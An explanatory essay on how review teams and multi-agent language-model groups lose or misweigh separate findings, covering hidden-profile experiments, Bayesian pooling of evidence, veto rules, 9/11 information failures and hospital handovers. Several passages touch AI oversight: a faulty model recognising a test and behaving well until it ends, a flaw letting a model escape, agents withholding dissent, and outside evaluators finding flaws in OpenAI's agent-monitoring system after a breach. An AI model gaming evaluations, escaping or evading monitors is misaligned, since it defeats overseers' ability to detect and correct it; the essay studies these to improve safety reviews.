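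Disagreement at the start helps too. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, gave 135 groups of three a personnel case with four candidates. Groups did worst when all their members began with the same wrong favourite. Stasser and Titus had also expected disagreement to help when they split members' initial preferences between B and C, but those groups chose A no more often than the rest. The later experiment is better evidence because it was much larger and built to test dissent. Still, the earlier result suggests that some kinds of disagreement may not help.

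A group that agrees too early can appoint somebody to disagree. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion. They also had more personal friction, which might make a decision harder to carry out. The benefit may shrink when the facts are more thoroughly hidden. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues tried a related advocacy procedure in *Information sampling and group decision making* and found that it brought out more shared facts as well as more unshared ones. A longer or livelier discussion therefore doesn't necessarily increase the proportion of unshared facts discussed.

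It also matters whether the members know each other. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups of three to identify the culprit in a criminal case. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same evidence, but groups where at least two members knew each other did best when each member held unique clues. The study found that strangers tended to add up their opinions, while acquaintances pooled their information. An outside assessor who first meets a company's staff at the release meeting is therefore at a disadvantage.

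### Do real reviewers behave like students?

A professional reviewer might reasonably object that the students had nothing to lose, worked from memory and had no special knowledge of the subject, whereas a release review has serious consequences and involves written reports and people with years of experience in their field.

Paying people to choose well does not seem to solve the problem. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes repeated the classic experiment with payments for choosing the best candidate. They also gave every characteristic a numerical rating, because as many as a third of the fully informed students in 1985 had preferred someone other than A. With the ratings, people agreed much more about what made a good candidate, but the groups still found the best one less often than they would have by guessing. A small payment is very different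 from responsibility for a dangerous product, so this result answers only part of the objection.

Stasser and Titus took the descriptions away before discussion, so their participants may have forgotten some of the information. But Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's participants had the full exchange in writing and still failed to choose the best option. A written record prevents forgetting, but does not make people weigh a late finding fairly. In the 1990s, Larson and colleagues used the same method with medical teams and found that they also favoured shared information. Specialists do have roles that everyone knows, which should help.

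A more serious limitation of the experiments is that researchers choose the facts so that the shared ones mislead. In ordinary work, the shared facts may usually point to the right decision, in which case a group loses little by ignoring private findings. Nobody has measured how often a release review contains a hidden profile. The experiments show how groups tend to fail when one exists, but a company cannot use the figure of eight times to estimate what share of its own decisions is wrong.

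### Groups of language models

Since 2025, researchers have given the same kind of task to groups of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Companies increasingly use several LLMs as agents that work on a problem together. The experiments also help test the explanations given for human groups, because an LLM can keep every fact in its context and has no career to protect.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a set of 65 hidden profile tasks called HiddenBench. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. They all know that a bridge leads to West City, that a tunnel leads to East Town, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is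 about to release water. Neither fact is alarming without the other. The remaining two agents hold a similar pair of facts about the tunnel, and the right answer is North Hill.

Across 15 models, groups with divided information answered 30.1 percent of tasks correctly after discussion, while single agents with all the information got 80.7 percent right. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67 percent in groups. Neither larger models nor models that did better alone were reliably better in groups.

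People did somewhat better than GPT-4.1 on the three tasks that both attempted. Human accuracy rose from 12.5 percent before discussion to 38.5 percent afterwards, while GPT-4.1's rose from about 1 percent to 23 percent. With all the facts, people scored 60.4 percent and GPT-4.1 scored 73 percent. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compares people and models on a logic puzzle in which players choose cards. People almost always mentioned a card that only one of them had picked, and did so early, whereas groups of models often never mentioned it.

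Li and colleagues then tried to find out whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to use them. They ran 18 of the tasks under different rules, with these success rates:

| Rule | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 4% | 17% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24% | 71% |
| Two rounds of structured exchange, then a decision | 80% | 73% |
| Every agent reveals everything at the start | 93% | 98% |

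The agents could evidently use the facts once they had them, but Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's human participants read everything and still kept to their first choice. A remedy that works on models by getting the facts shared may therefore help people less.

In the structured exchange, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. A review meeting could easily do the same. The size of the gain is uncertain, though, because the starting scores vary. Under free discussion, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55 percent on the full set of tasks but only 17 percent on these 18.

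Devil's advocates had mixed effects. When Li and colleagues told one of four agents to dissent, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23 to 49 percent, but Gemini-2.5-Flash's fell from 89 to 31 percent. Larger groups gained less from discussion, which added 35 percentage points to accuracy with three agents and almost nothing with seven. However, most group sizes were tested on only five to seven tasks.

These models date from 2025 or earlier. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, tested nine models, some of them newer, on a version in which some agents had enough evidence to solve the task alone. The question was whether those agents could win over a mistaken majority. The researchers compared what each agent told the group with what it answered in a separate, private query. They describe the outcome with three rates:

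- *c*, how often an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway;
- *a*, how often an agent that does so also changes its private answer;
- γ, how much more often visible dissent moves agents from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

A small minority with the right answer grows if (1 − *c*)γ is larger than *ca*, where *c* is how often agents hide their disagreement. This means that *c* must stay below γ/(γ + *a*). With γ = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, for example, the limit is 0.6/1.1, or about 55 percent. Above that limit, the group settles on the wrong answer.

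The experiments broadly followed this pattern. Agents told to value cohesion hid more dissent and gained less from discussion, and instructions to be honest had the opposite effect. Models that reason at length before answering hid less dissent, but they adopted the majority's answer more readily, and turning their reasoning off improved the groups' results. However, when Mansuri and colleagues forced agents to always state their private answer, only one of four models improved, because the other three had hardly been hiding anything.

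Agents can also lose information through the way they report their findings. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes one agent that knows which type of connector a customer ordered and another that knows which type arrived. If there are two equally likely types, each agent can only put the chance of a match at 50 percent. They learn nothing by exchanging those percentages, but can tell whether the connectors match if they exchange the types.

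In a harder version of this task, groups that combined only probabilities got 44 of 60 cases right, and groups that passed on the underlying facts got all 60. The two larger models had calculated their own probabilities perfectly, so the information was lost in the reporting. Probabilities were enough in a different task, where each agent had an independent sensor reading of the same machine. The findings of separate review teams can resemble either task. If a security team and an alignment team each enter only a risk score on a form, nobody who reads it can tell that the flaw the security team found gives the model a way to escape, or that the alignment team found the same model misbehaving.

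## How should separate findings be added up?

Reviewers who share the facts behind their scores still have to decide how much those facts together should change their minds. If the findings are independent, probability theory gives an exact answer, and the combined risk can be far higher than any single team would report.

### Independent findings multiply

Suppose a developer knows from experience that 5 percent of its candidate models have a serious fault. Four teams review a new candidate, and each finds something mildly worrying. Each finding turns up in 30 percent of faulty models and 10 percent of sound ones. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

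A finding's likelihood ratio is the probability of the finding if the fault exists divided by its probability if the fault does not exist. Here it is 30/10, or 3. We can see the combined effect of four such findings by starting with 200,000 hypothetical candidates and keeping only those that show each finding in turn.

| Findings | Faulty models left | Sound models left | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
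| None yet | 10,000 | 190,000 | 5% |
| One | 3,000 | 19,000 | 14% |
| Two | 900 | 1,900 | 32% |
| Three | 270 | 190 | 59% |
| Four | 81 | 19 | 81% |

Each row keeps 30 percent of the faulty models and 10 percent of the sound ones, so the odds of a fault (faulty models divided by sound ones) triple every time. In general:

posterior odds = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

The prior odds are the odds before the review, the posterior odds are those after it, and each L is the likelihood ratio of one finding. In the example, the posterior odds are 1/19 × 3⁴ = 81/19, which is a probability of 81 percent.

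The rule requires findings to be independent both among faulty models and among sound ones, so that within each group, one finding makes the others neither more nor less likely. Chu and Shen's connector task breaks this condition. Each agent's fact was uninformative alone, with a ratio of 1, but the two facts together settled the question. Someone therefore has to check how the findings relate to each other before multiplying their ratios.

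### How likely must a fault be to justify holding back?

The answer depends on what each mistake costs. Let M be the cost of a miss (releasing a faulty product) and F the cost of a false alarm (holding back a sound one). If the chance of a fault is p, releasing costs p × M on average and holding back costs (1 − p) × F. The two are equal at

p* = F / (F + M)

and above that point holding back is cheaper. If a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, p* is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent.

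Each of the four teams, working alone, puts the chance of a fault at 14 percent and has no reason to object. Someone with all four findings would put it at 81 percent and stop the release. None of the teams has made an error, so better work within each team would not solve the problem.

Medical researchers derived the same formula for deciding whether to treat a patient when the diagnosis is uncertain. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. They note that doctors have not used it widely, and they warn against counting an outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the severity. A reviewer who reports 40 percent instead of 14 because the fault would be terrible makes this mistake, since M already includes the severity.

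The formula also does not specify whose costs count. A company that bears only half the cost of a miss, and ignores the rest, would set M at 2 and its threshold at 33 percent. It would then release a model with a 32 percent chance of a serious fault.

Developers can often test again before deciding whether to release a model or hold it back. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, gave doctors two thresholds. Below the lower one they withhold treatment, above the upper one they treat without further testing, and in between they run the test and follow its result. Suppose one more test would catch 80 percent of faulty models and wrongly flag 10 percent of sound ones, and that running it causes a twentieth of the loss from a false alarm. With F at 1 and M at 4, the average loss from testing and following the result is 0.2p × 4 + 0.1(1 − p) + 0.05,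 or 0.15 + 0.7p. This is lower than the loss from releasing at once if p is above about 4.5 percent, and lower than the loss from holding back if p is below 50 percent. A team that puts p at 14 percent should therefore ask for the test if it is available. At 81 percent, the developer should hold the model back without waiting for the test.

### Four reports of one observation

The 81 percent figure is right only if the four teams made separate observations. But an alignment researcher may have seen something odd in a log and mentioned it to a security tester, who raised it with the product team, who told a lawyer. All four teams would then report a concern, but the decision-maker would have only one piece of evidence because the reports all come from the same observation.

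| What the four findings rest on | Calculation | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent sources | 1/19 × 3⁴ | 81% |
| Two independent sources | 1/19 × 3² | 32% |
| One source | 1/19 × 3 | 14% |

With a threshold of 20 percent, it takes two sources to stop the release. The number of worried teams is not very informative by itself, so somebody has to trace each finding back to what the team observed. Teams can share a source even without talking to each other, for instance if they all tested the same early snapshot of the model or took their tasks from the same collection.

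Real cases usually fall between these rows because the teams' evidence partly overlaps. Dietrich (2004), in *Opinion pooling under asymmetric information*, worked out how to merge people's probabilities however their information overlaps. A company could use such a method only if it had recorded which evidence each team relied on.

### What is a clean result worth?

Suppose that, after the four worrying findings, a fifth team runs an independent test and the model passes. This result also has a likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a faulty model would pass the test divided by the chance that a sound one would. The ratio is usually below 1, so a pass lowers the odds of a fault.

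| The fifth team's test | Ratio of a clean result | Chance of a fault afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Flags 80% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones | 0.2/0.9 = 0.22 | 49% |
| Flags 15% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones | 0.85/0.9 = 0.94 | 80% |
| Flags 10% of both | 0.9/0.9 = 1 | 81% |

This calculation does not use the model's score. Getting 99 percent of a set of maths problems right is evidence against a fault only if a faulty model would have done worse. The GPT-4o user trials, for example, had a ratio near 1 as evidence about flattery, meaning that a model was about as likely to pass them with the fault as without it. The ratio is also near 1 if a faulty model can recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

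Combining weak tests does not help much either. Even ten independent clean results from the test in the middle row would lower the chance of a fault only from 81 to 71 percent. The drop would be smaller if the tests shared a blind spot.

### Votes and vetoes

Many organisations ask each reviewer to approve or object and use a rule to turn the answers into a decision, without ever calculating odds. Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared two such rules in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. In a hierarchy a project needs every reviewer's approval, and in a polyarchy one approval is enough. Reviewers in both sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones, but the rule affects which of these mistakes the organisation makes.

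Take two independent reviewers who each catch 70 percent of faulty models and wrongly reject 10 percent of sound ones.

| Rule | Faulty models released | Sound models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 30% | 10% |
| Both must approve | 0.3² = 9% | 1 − 0.9² = 19% |
| Either may approve | 1 − 0.7² = 51% | 0.1² = 1% |

If 5 percent of models are faulty, the double veto is better than letting either reviewer approve only when a miss is more than about eight times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 4, the double veto has an average loss of about 0.20 per model, the same as releasing everything without review. Letting either reviewer approve has an average loss of 0.11. The double veto does worse here because it blocks a fifth of sound models, and most models are sound. A fault that could kill people or shut down other companies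 would easily pass the eightfold threshold, but one that makes a chatbot tiresome might not.

Sound releases are more likely to be blocked when more teams hold a veto. If ten teams each have a veto and each independently raises a false alarm on 10 percent of sound releases, together they will block 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, of them. Managers will then probably start to overrule objections, or the teams will learn to object less.

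A committee can set the number of objections needed to block a release anywhere from one to all of its reviewers. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) examines how much agreement a committee should demand, given the two kinds of error and the cost of more reviews. If ten reviewers with the error rates above block a model only when at least three object, they stop 7 percent of sound models and release fewer than 0.2 percent of faulty ones. These figures, which look far better than those for ten vetoes, assume that all ten reviewers can detect the same fault.

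Review teams usually specialise. Suppose only the security team can detect a certain fault, and the other nine teams object to 10 percent of models whether or not they have it. Requiring three objections to block a release would let through 83 percent of the models with that fault, while giving all ten teams a veto would let through 12 percent. Counting objections works better when reviewers examine the same thing. A company might therefore give vetoes to a few specialists who have low false-alarm rates and whose findings no other team could make, and count the other teams' objections.

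None of these rules would stop the model with four mild findings. Every team puts the chance of a fault below 20 percent, so all four approve.

### What is lost when teams send only "pass" or "fail"?

Radar engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s. Sending data was expensive, so each station reduced its data to a short message, and a central processor combined the messages. The study of this problem is called distributed detection, and it began with *Detection with Distributed Sensors* (Tenney and Sandell, 1981).

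To see what a short message leaves out, suppose each review can end in three ways.

| Result of one team's review | In faulty models | In sound models | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong warning | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| Mild worry | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Nothing found | 30% | 85% | 0.35 |

A team with a strong warning puts the chance of a fault at 30 percent and reports "fail". A team with a mild worry puts it at 14 percent and reports "pass", as does a team that found nothing. Each team therefore passes 60 percent of faulty models and 95 percent of sound ones, so a "pass" has a likelihood ratio of 0.63. A decision-maker who receives four passes and calculates correctly will put the chance of a fault at 0.8 percent, even if all four teams had a mild worry and their combined evidence supports 81 percent.

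If teams may send only one of two words, they should use a lower bar for reporting than for holding a product back. If each team says "flag" for a mild worry as well as a strong warning, four flags bring the chance of a fault to 96 percent. This figure overstates the danger, because the decision-maker cannot tell mild worries from strong warnings, but it leads to the right decision. Tsitsiklis, in *Decentralized Detection*, makes the general point that the most useful messages to the centre may be very poor verdicts if read as each sensor's own decision. A form with the question "Would you release this model?" collects verdicts, but the decision-maker needs to know how strongly each team's evidence points towards a fault.

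Tenney and Sandell proved that each sensor should compare its own likelihood ratio with a threshold. According to Tsitsiklis, they considered only two sensors, each choosing between two messages about two possible states of the world, and they evaluated the sensors' own decisions, with no final decision at the centre. Later researchers extended the result to many sensors and to a centre that multiplies the likelihood ratios of the messages it receives. A sensor can be so poor that the centre should ignore whatever it sends, as it would a test with a likelihood ratio of 1.

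Slightly more detailed messages recover most of the loss. Chamberland and Veeravalli (2007), in *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications*, report that in most detection problems the first few bits of a message hold most of the useful information. Two bits are enough for a four-step scale such as "nothing found", "slight worry", "serious worry" and "stop". Adding sensors can also make up for less detailed messages. In one problem with normally distributed measurements and a strong signal, *Hardware Complexity of Binary Distributed Detection Systems with Isolated Local Bayesian Detectors* shows that twice as many sensors sending only yes or no do at least as well as the original number sending their full measurements. A developer can add points to a scale on a form much more easily than it can double its number of review teams.

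All these results assume independent observations. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) notes that when observations depend on each other, a sensor can no longer rely on its own likelihood ratio alone, and finding the best rule is in general intractable. The paper also compares sensors that all report to one centre with sensors in a chain, where each passes a verdict to the next. A chain of two can do at least as well as two sensors reporting to a centre, but in a long chain the chance of a miss falls much more slowly as sensors are added than it does with a centre, and one broken link does great damage. A finding passed from tester to team lead to department head to executive goes through such a chain.

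### Can a decision-maker just average the teams' probabilities?

Some organisations ask each team for a probability and combine the answers. The simplest method is a linear pool, which is the ordinary average. A logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds and turns the result back into a probability. If all four teams report 14 percent, both methods return 14 percent.

Averaging the teams' reports is right if they had the same information, but badly wrong if each had its own, because an average can never be higher than the highest report. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) defend rules without this limit, under which several people's opinions can support each other and lead to a belief stronger than any of them reported. The researchers call this effect synergy.

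One such rule, upco, multiplies people's odds together. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains that, for opinions about objective chances, this in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. The rule needs care when everyone starts from the same low prior. Multiplying the four teams' odds of 3/19 gives less than a tenth of one percent, because this counts the rarity of faults four times. The decision-maker must first divide each team's odds by the prior odds of 1/19, which leaves a likelihood ratio of 3, then multiply the four ratios together and multiply the result by the prior odds once.

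The choice between the two averages can decide whether a product is released. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the logarithmic pool of 0.1 percent and 50 percent as about 3 percent. The linear pool is 25 percent. An organisation with a risk threshold of 20 percent would therefore stop the product if it used the linear pool and release it if it used the logarithmic pool. The logarithmic pool gives great weight to a team that is nearly certain. This is sensible if the team has good grounds, but dangerous if its confidence comes from a test that could not have found the fault.

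*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) also describes a formal defect in each pool. The result of a linear pool depends on when new evidence arrives. If two teams report 10 and 50 percent, their average is 30 percent, and a new finding with a ratio of 3 raises it to 56 percent. If both teams learn of the finding before they report, they give 25 and 75 percent, and the average is 50 percent. A logarithmic pool gives the same answer in either order, but its result depends on how people sort faults into types. Suppose one team puts the chance of a security fault at 1 percent and of deception at 19 percent, another team reverses these figures, and no model has both faults. Both teams then put the chance of some fault at 20 percent, but pooling by type gives about 5 percent for each fault, or about 10 percent in total. No formula can avoid both defects.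 Some statisticians reply that a group is not a person, so its pooled probability need not behave like one person's beliefs.

Dietrich and List, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, conclude that a linear pool, which is a weighted average of probabilities, may be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way to reach the truth. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that the plain average often beats more sophisticated methods, which tend to overfit, although logarithmic pools typically do better still on real forecasts. A company that has only the teams' probabilities can reasonably average them. If it can get their evidence, it should combine that instead, because pooling matters most when findings that look minor separately add up to a serious risk, and an average hides this.

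### If the ratios are guesses

The obvious objection is that nobody knows the likelihood ratio of a tester's unease. Frontier models are few and each differs from the last, so a company has few past cases from which to estimate it. Even the 5 percent prior would be a guess in practice, and multiplying guesses can make the result look more precise than it is.

One answer is to use ranges, which *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the field, discusses as imprecise probabilities. If the ratio of each of the four findings lies anywhere between 2 and 5, the pooled chance of a fault lies between 46 and 97 percent. This range is very wide, but all of it is above 20 percent, so the decision stays the same. Even four independent findings with a ratio of only 1.5 each would reach 21 percent. But the decision can change if the prior is also too high. With a prior of 1 percent and ratios of 2, the chance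 is only 14 percent.

If the four findings rest on two sources, the same range of ratios gives anything from 17 to 57 percent. The guesses are then no longer enough to decide on, and the developer would do better to run another test than to argue about the numbers. In this example, knowing how many independent sources there are matters more than estimating any one ratio precisely, and a reviewer can often find out by asking each team what it saw and where.

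People who cannot agree on how bad each mistake would be can start from the probability and work out what ratio between the two would justify holding back. At 14 percent, holding back is right only if a miss is more than about six times as bad as a false alarm. At 81 percent, it is right unless a false alarm is more than four times as bad as a miss. Most people could judge whether a case meets those conditions without assigning a value to either mistake.

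A company can also improve its guesses by planting a known fault in a test model and seeing which teams notice. This shows how often a finding appears when the fault exists. To learn how often the same finding appears without the fault, the company has to record the concerns testers raised about models that later proved sound. People would otherwise have little reason to keep those records, since nothing went wrong.

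## What keeps reviewers from sharing findings, and what helps?

Decision-makers can't weigh a finding that a review team doesn't share. Reviewers hold findings back for several reasons, some of them good. The best-documented example comes from intelligence work, where the CIA knew enough to look for two future 9/11 hijackers more than a year and a half before the FBI began searching for them.

### Two hijackers and two agencies

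Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi were two of the five men who crashed American Airlines Flight 77 into the Pentagon on 11 September 2001, according to *Two September 11 Hijackers*, a chapter of a report by the US Justice Department's inspector general. The CIA had tracked Mihdhar to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000, then lost track of him in Bangkok.

In June 2001, FBI agents in New York were investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of the USS Cole, an American warship. *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, describes what these agents knew and what others could have told them.

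| Subject | Held elsewhere in the government | Held by the FBI agents in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Mihdhar | CIA: he had a US visa and had named New York as his destination | Nothing about his visa |
| Hazmi | CIA: he had flown to Los Angeles in January 2000 | Nothing about his flight |
| Khallad, a senior al-Qaeda figure | CIA: a source had picked him out in a photograph of the Kuala Lumpur meeting | He had helped to direct the Cole bombing |
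| A suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East | NSA, the signals intelligence agency: its reports linked Mihdhar to the facility | They knew of the facility from an earlier bombing case |

On 11 June an analyst from FBI headquarters and one from the CIA met the agents. The FBI analyst showed them photographs from Kuala Lumpur, and the agents asked why anybody had been following these men. She had read the NSA reports but did not share their contents, because criminal investigators could see them only with permission from a Justice Department office. The CIA analyst knew about the visa, the flight and Khallad, but did not mention them. He later said that he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. The FBI analyst had assumed that he would speak up if he knew the answers. Mihdhar received a new US visa two days later and flew to New York on 4 July.

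Two other people had access to the CIA's records and contacts in both agencies. In May, a CIA official on loan to the FBI reread the old cables, including those about the visa and the flight. He concluded that something bad was under way, but he was thinking about Malaysia and did not check whether either man was in the United States. He later asked an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA to review the same material in her free time. She began on 24 July, reached the cable about Los Angeles on 21 August, and immediately understood its significance. The next day, immigration officials told her that Mihdhar had entered the country in July. Access to the records had not been enough for the CIA official, whose agency tended to focus on regions, while the FBI tended to focus on people.

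A misunderstanding of the rules then kept a willing investigator out of the search for Mihdhar. The analyst at FBI headquarters sent New York a request to find Mihdhar, but marked it "routine", which allowed 30 days for a reply. When one of the Cole investigators wanted to help, she told him that he couldn't because of "the wall", a set of rules separating intelligence work from criminal cases. The Commission concluded that she had misunderstood the rules. He could have searched under the existing Cole case, and the NSA had already approved passing its information to him. Instead the search went to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead before.

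The NSA reports were restricted in June, but the analyst could have asked for permission to share them. The Commission believes a larger search might have found the two men, but that even if the investigators had started on 23 August, they would have needed luck as well as skill.

### Six barriers

The Commission describes two other failures from the same summer. Immigration officers arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student whom an FBI agent in Minneapolis suspected of planning a hijacking. The CIA received several reports about Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks, but did not connect them.

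| Barrier | Example from 2001 | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limits | An FBI analyst kept a criminal investigator out of the search for Mihdhar | A lawyer who knows the whole case gives a quick ruling |
| Secrecy rules | Criminal investigators needed permission to see NSA reports | Each restricted report names someone who can grant access |
| Incompatible records | Reports referred to Mohammed by at least three names, and several CIA units handled them | One file for each person or product |
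| Loss of detail in summaries | An FBI message to six agencies left out the case agent's belief that Moussaoui planned a hijacking | Summaries include the judgement of those closest to the case |
| Fear of blame | An FBI analyst thought an agent had to destroy his copy of a request because it contained restricted material | Managers protect people who share in good faith |
| Not knowing who needs a finding | The CIA's director saw Moussaoui as the FBI's case and did not raise it with the FBI or the White House | Somebody has the job of matching findings with the people who can use them |

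Gaps in a shared record can mislead people who search it. Before the June meeting, the FBI analyst searched an intelligence database and found nothing about Mihdhar's visa, because the CIA had not distributed its reports on him. She could not tell whether the information did not exist or was somewhere she could not look.

Fear of blame is the hardest barrier to document because people seldom admit to it. The analyst in the table, for example, may simply have wanted to obey the law as she understood it. But officials do have more to fear from sharing too much than too little, because passing on a restricted report breaks a rule and leaves a record, while keeping quiet usually causes no visible harm. AI developers have another reason to be cautious, since a written warning can become evidence in a lawsuit.

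### The case for keeping some findings back

The 9/11 Commission's final report (2004) recommended that agencies reward people for sharing information as well as punish them for leaks. It proposed that each intelligence report begin with the facts, separated from sources and methods and written in the most shareable form that was still meaningful. Readers who needed more detail could request it over a network that recorded every request. The Commission also asked the president to protect the privacy of people described in shared records.

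Privacy was one reason for the wall. The FBI could get an intelligence warrant by showing that someone was probably working for a foreign power, which is a different test from showing probable cause of a crime. If prosecutors could freely use information from these warrants, they could avoid the protections of ordinary criminal law. AI developers have a similar problem with transcripts. A conversation that shows a model misbehaving may also contain a customer's medical history, which most colleagues don't need in order to use the finding.

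The government also limited what it shared for fear of leaks. In August 2001 the president received a briefing on Bin Laden's determination to attack inside the United States. The next day a wider group of senior officials got a version with the same title but without the reference to hijackings or the roughly 70 related FBI investigations. These shorter briefs usually left out details to protect sources, but this one also left out much of the information that suggested the danger might be close.

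Sharing more would have made overload worse. The president's daily briefings had already included more than 40 articles related to Bin Laden that year. Dale Watson, the FBI's head of counterterrorism, told the Commission he wished 500 analysts had been studying the threat instead of two. If the CIA had sent those two analysts every cable it had, they might well have missed the one about Los Angeles.

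### A handover that hospitals have tested

Hospitals have a simpler version of the problem every day, when a doctor going off duty tells the next one about the patients. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested a standard way of doing this in nine children's units in the United States and Canada. The method is called I-PASS, after its five parts:

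- illness severity, or how sick the patient is;
- a patient summary;
- an action list of what remains to be done;
- situation awareness and contingency plans, which cover what might go wrong and what to do then;
- synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back.

The researchers recorded errors for six months, trained the doctors over the next six, then recorded errors again during the same months as the first period. They reviewed 10,740 admissions, 5,516 before the training and 5,224 after it.

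| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that was not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 (no significant change) |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 (no significant change) |

Errors fell by 23 percent and preventable harm by 30 percent. Handover time barely changed, rising from 2.4 to 2.5 minutes per patient.

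All nine units switched to I-PASS, so the study had no comparison group, and other improvements during those months could have contributed. The steady rate of non-preventable harm is some evidence against this, because a general change in the patients or in record-keeping would probably have affected it too. The nurses who looked for errors knew which period they were in, but the two doctors who classified each incident did not.

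The results also varied widely between hospitals. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine, although handovers improved at all nine. About two thirds of the net fall, adjusted for the number of admissions, came from two hospitals that had started with more than 50 errors per 100 admissions. Hospitals with unusually high error rates tend to improve somewhat even without a programme. The programme also combined the I-PASS format with workshops, observation and a publicity campaign, so nobody can tell which part reduced errors.

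Later studies had mixed results. Boston Children's Hospital's *I-PASS this patient to you* reports that harmful events fell by almost half in a second study, which covered 32 hospitals of various kinds, including some for adults. Boston Children's employs leaders of the programme, so it has an interest in the result. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) analysed 705 written handovers and found that most of the improvements lasted 18 months. They found no significant change in readmissions or in several complications, but these may depend on much besides handovers. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* points out that the studies of trainee doctors don't establish how well the method suits experienced ones.

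A release review could easily borrow the format. Its last step, in which the receiver repeats the information back, may be the most worth copying because the sender can correct any misunderstanding at once. A tester who fills in a form doesn't find out how the reader understood it. The comparison is limited, though, because a doctor going off duty knows who needs the information and has every right to pass it on, which may not be true of a reviewer.

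### When the finding itself is dangerous

AI developers have good reason to restrict some findings even among their own staff. A colleague can't judge a warning that a model gave real help with a pathogen without knowing which step the model solved, and an attacker would want the same information. A method of breaking into a computer system is just as sensitive until somebody repairs the flaw. Each additional employee who can open such a report gives a thief another account to try. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the large developers support, published a brief on reporting tiers for biological safety tests.

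A company may also cut off access to the model. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved and ended its own researchers' access to it. This protected others from a dangerous model, but it also stopped staff from testing new explanations of what the model had done.

Outside testers usually have to accept limits on what they publish. AI companies fear that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risk, each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on site using OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad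 summary. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary, and the two groups could not independently disclose what it removed.

These terms did not stop OpenAI from using the findings, and it said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. Outsiders lose more, because another developer might have the same weakness in its monitoring but cannot look for it without the details. Readers of the summary also cannot tell whether the evaluators found nothing on some point or OpenAI removed what they found.

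METR was more open about the gaps in its November 2026 report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The investigation took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR told readers that some of the findings that most shaped its risk conclusions had been redacted. Readers still cannot check those conclusions, but they know that some of the evidence is missing.

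### On what terms did outsiders study the Hugging Face breach?

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood study how its agents had behaved. They worked for six days across July and August and published a 91-page report, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. OpenAI had first planned a two-day visit, then invited the team back twice because the data had gaps.

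METR had already proposed what a thorough investigation would need, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Greenblatt's (2026) *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* shows that the team got only part of it.

| What METR wanted for a full investigation | What the team got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the prototype, which accounted for roughly 95 percent of the activity |
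| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, almost all from 7–13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations that OpenAI arranged |
| Searches of training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |

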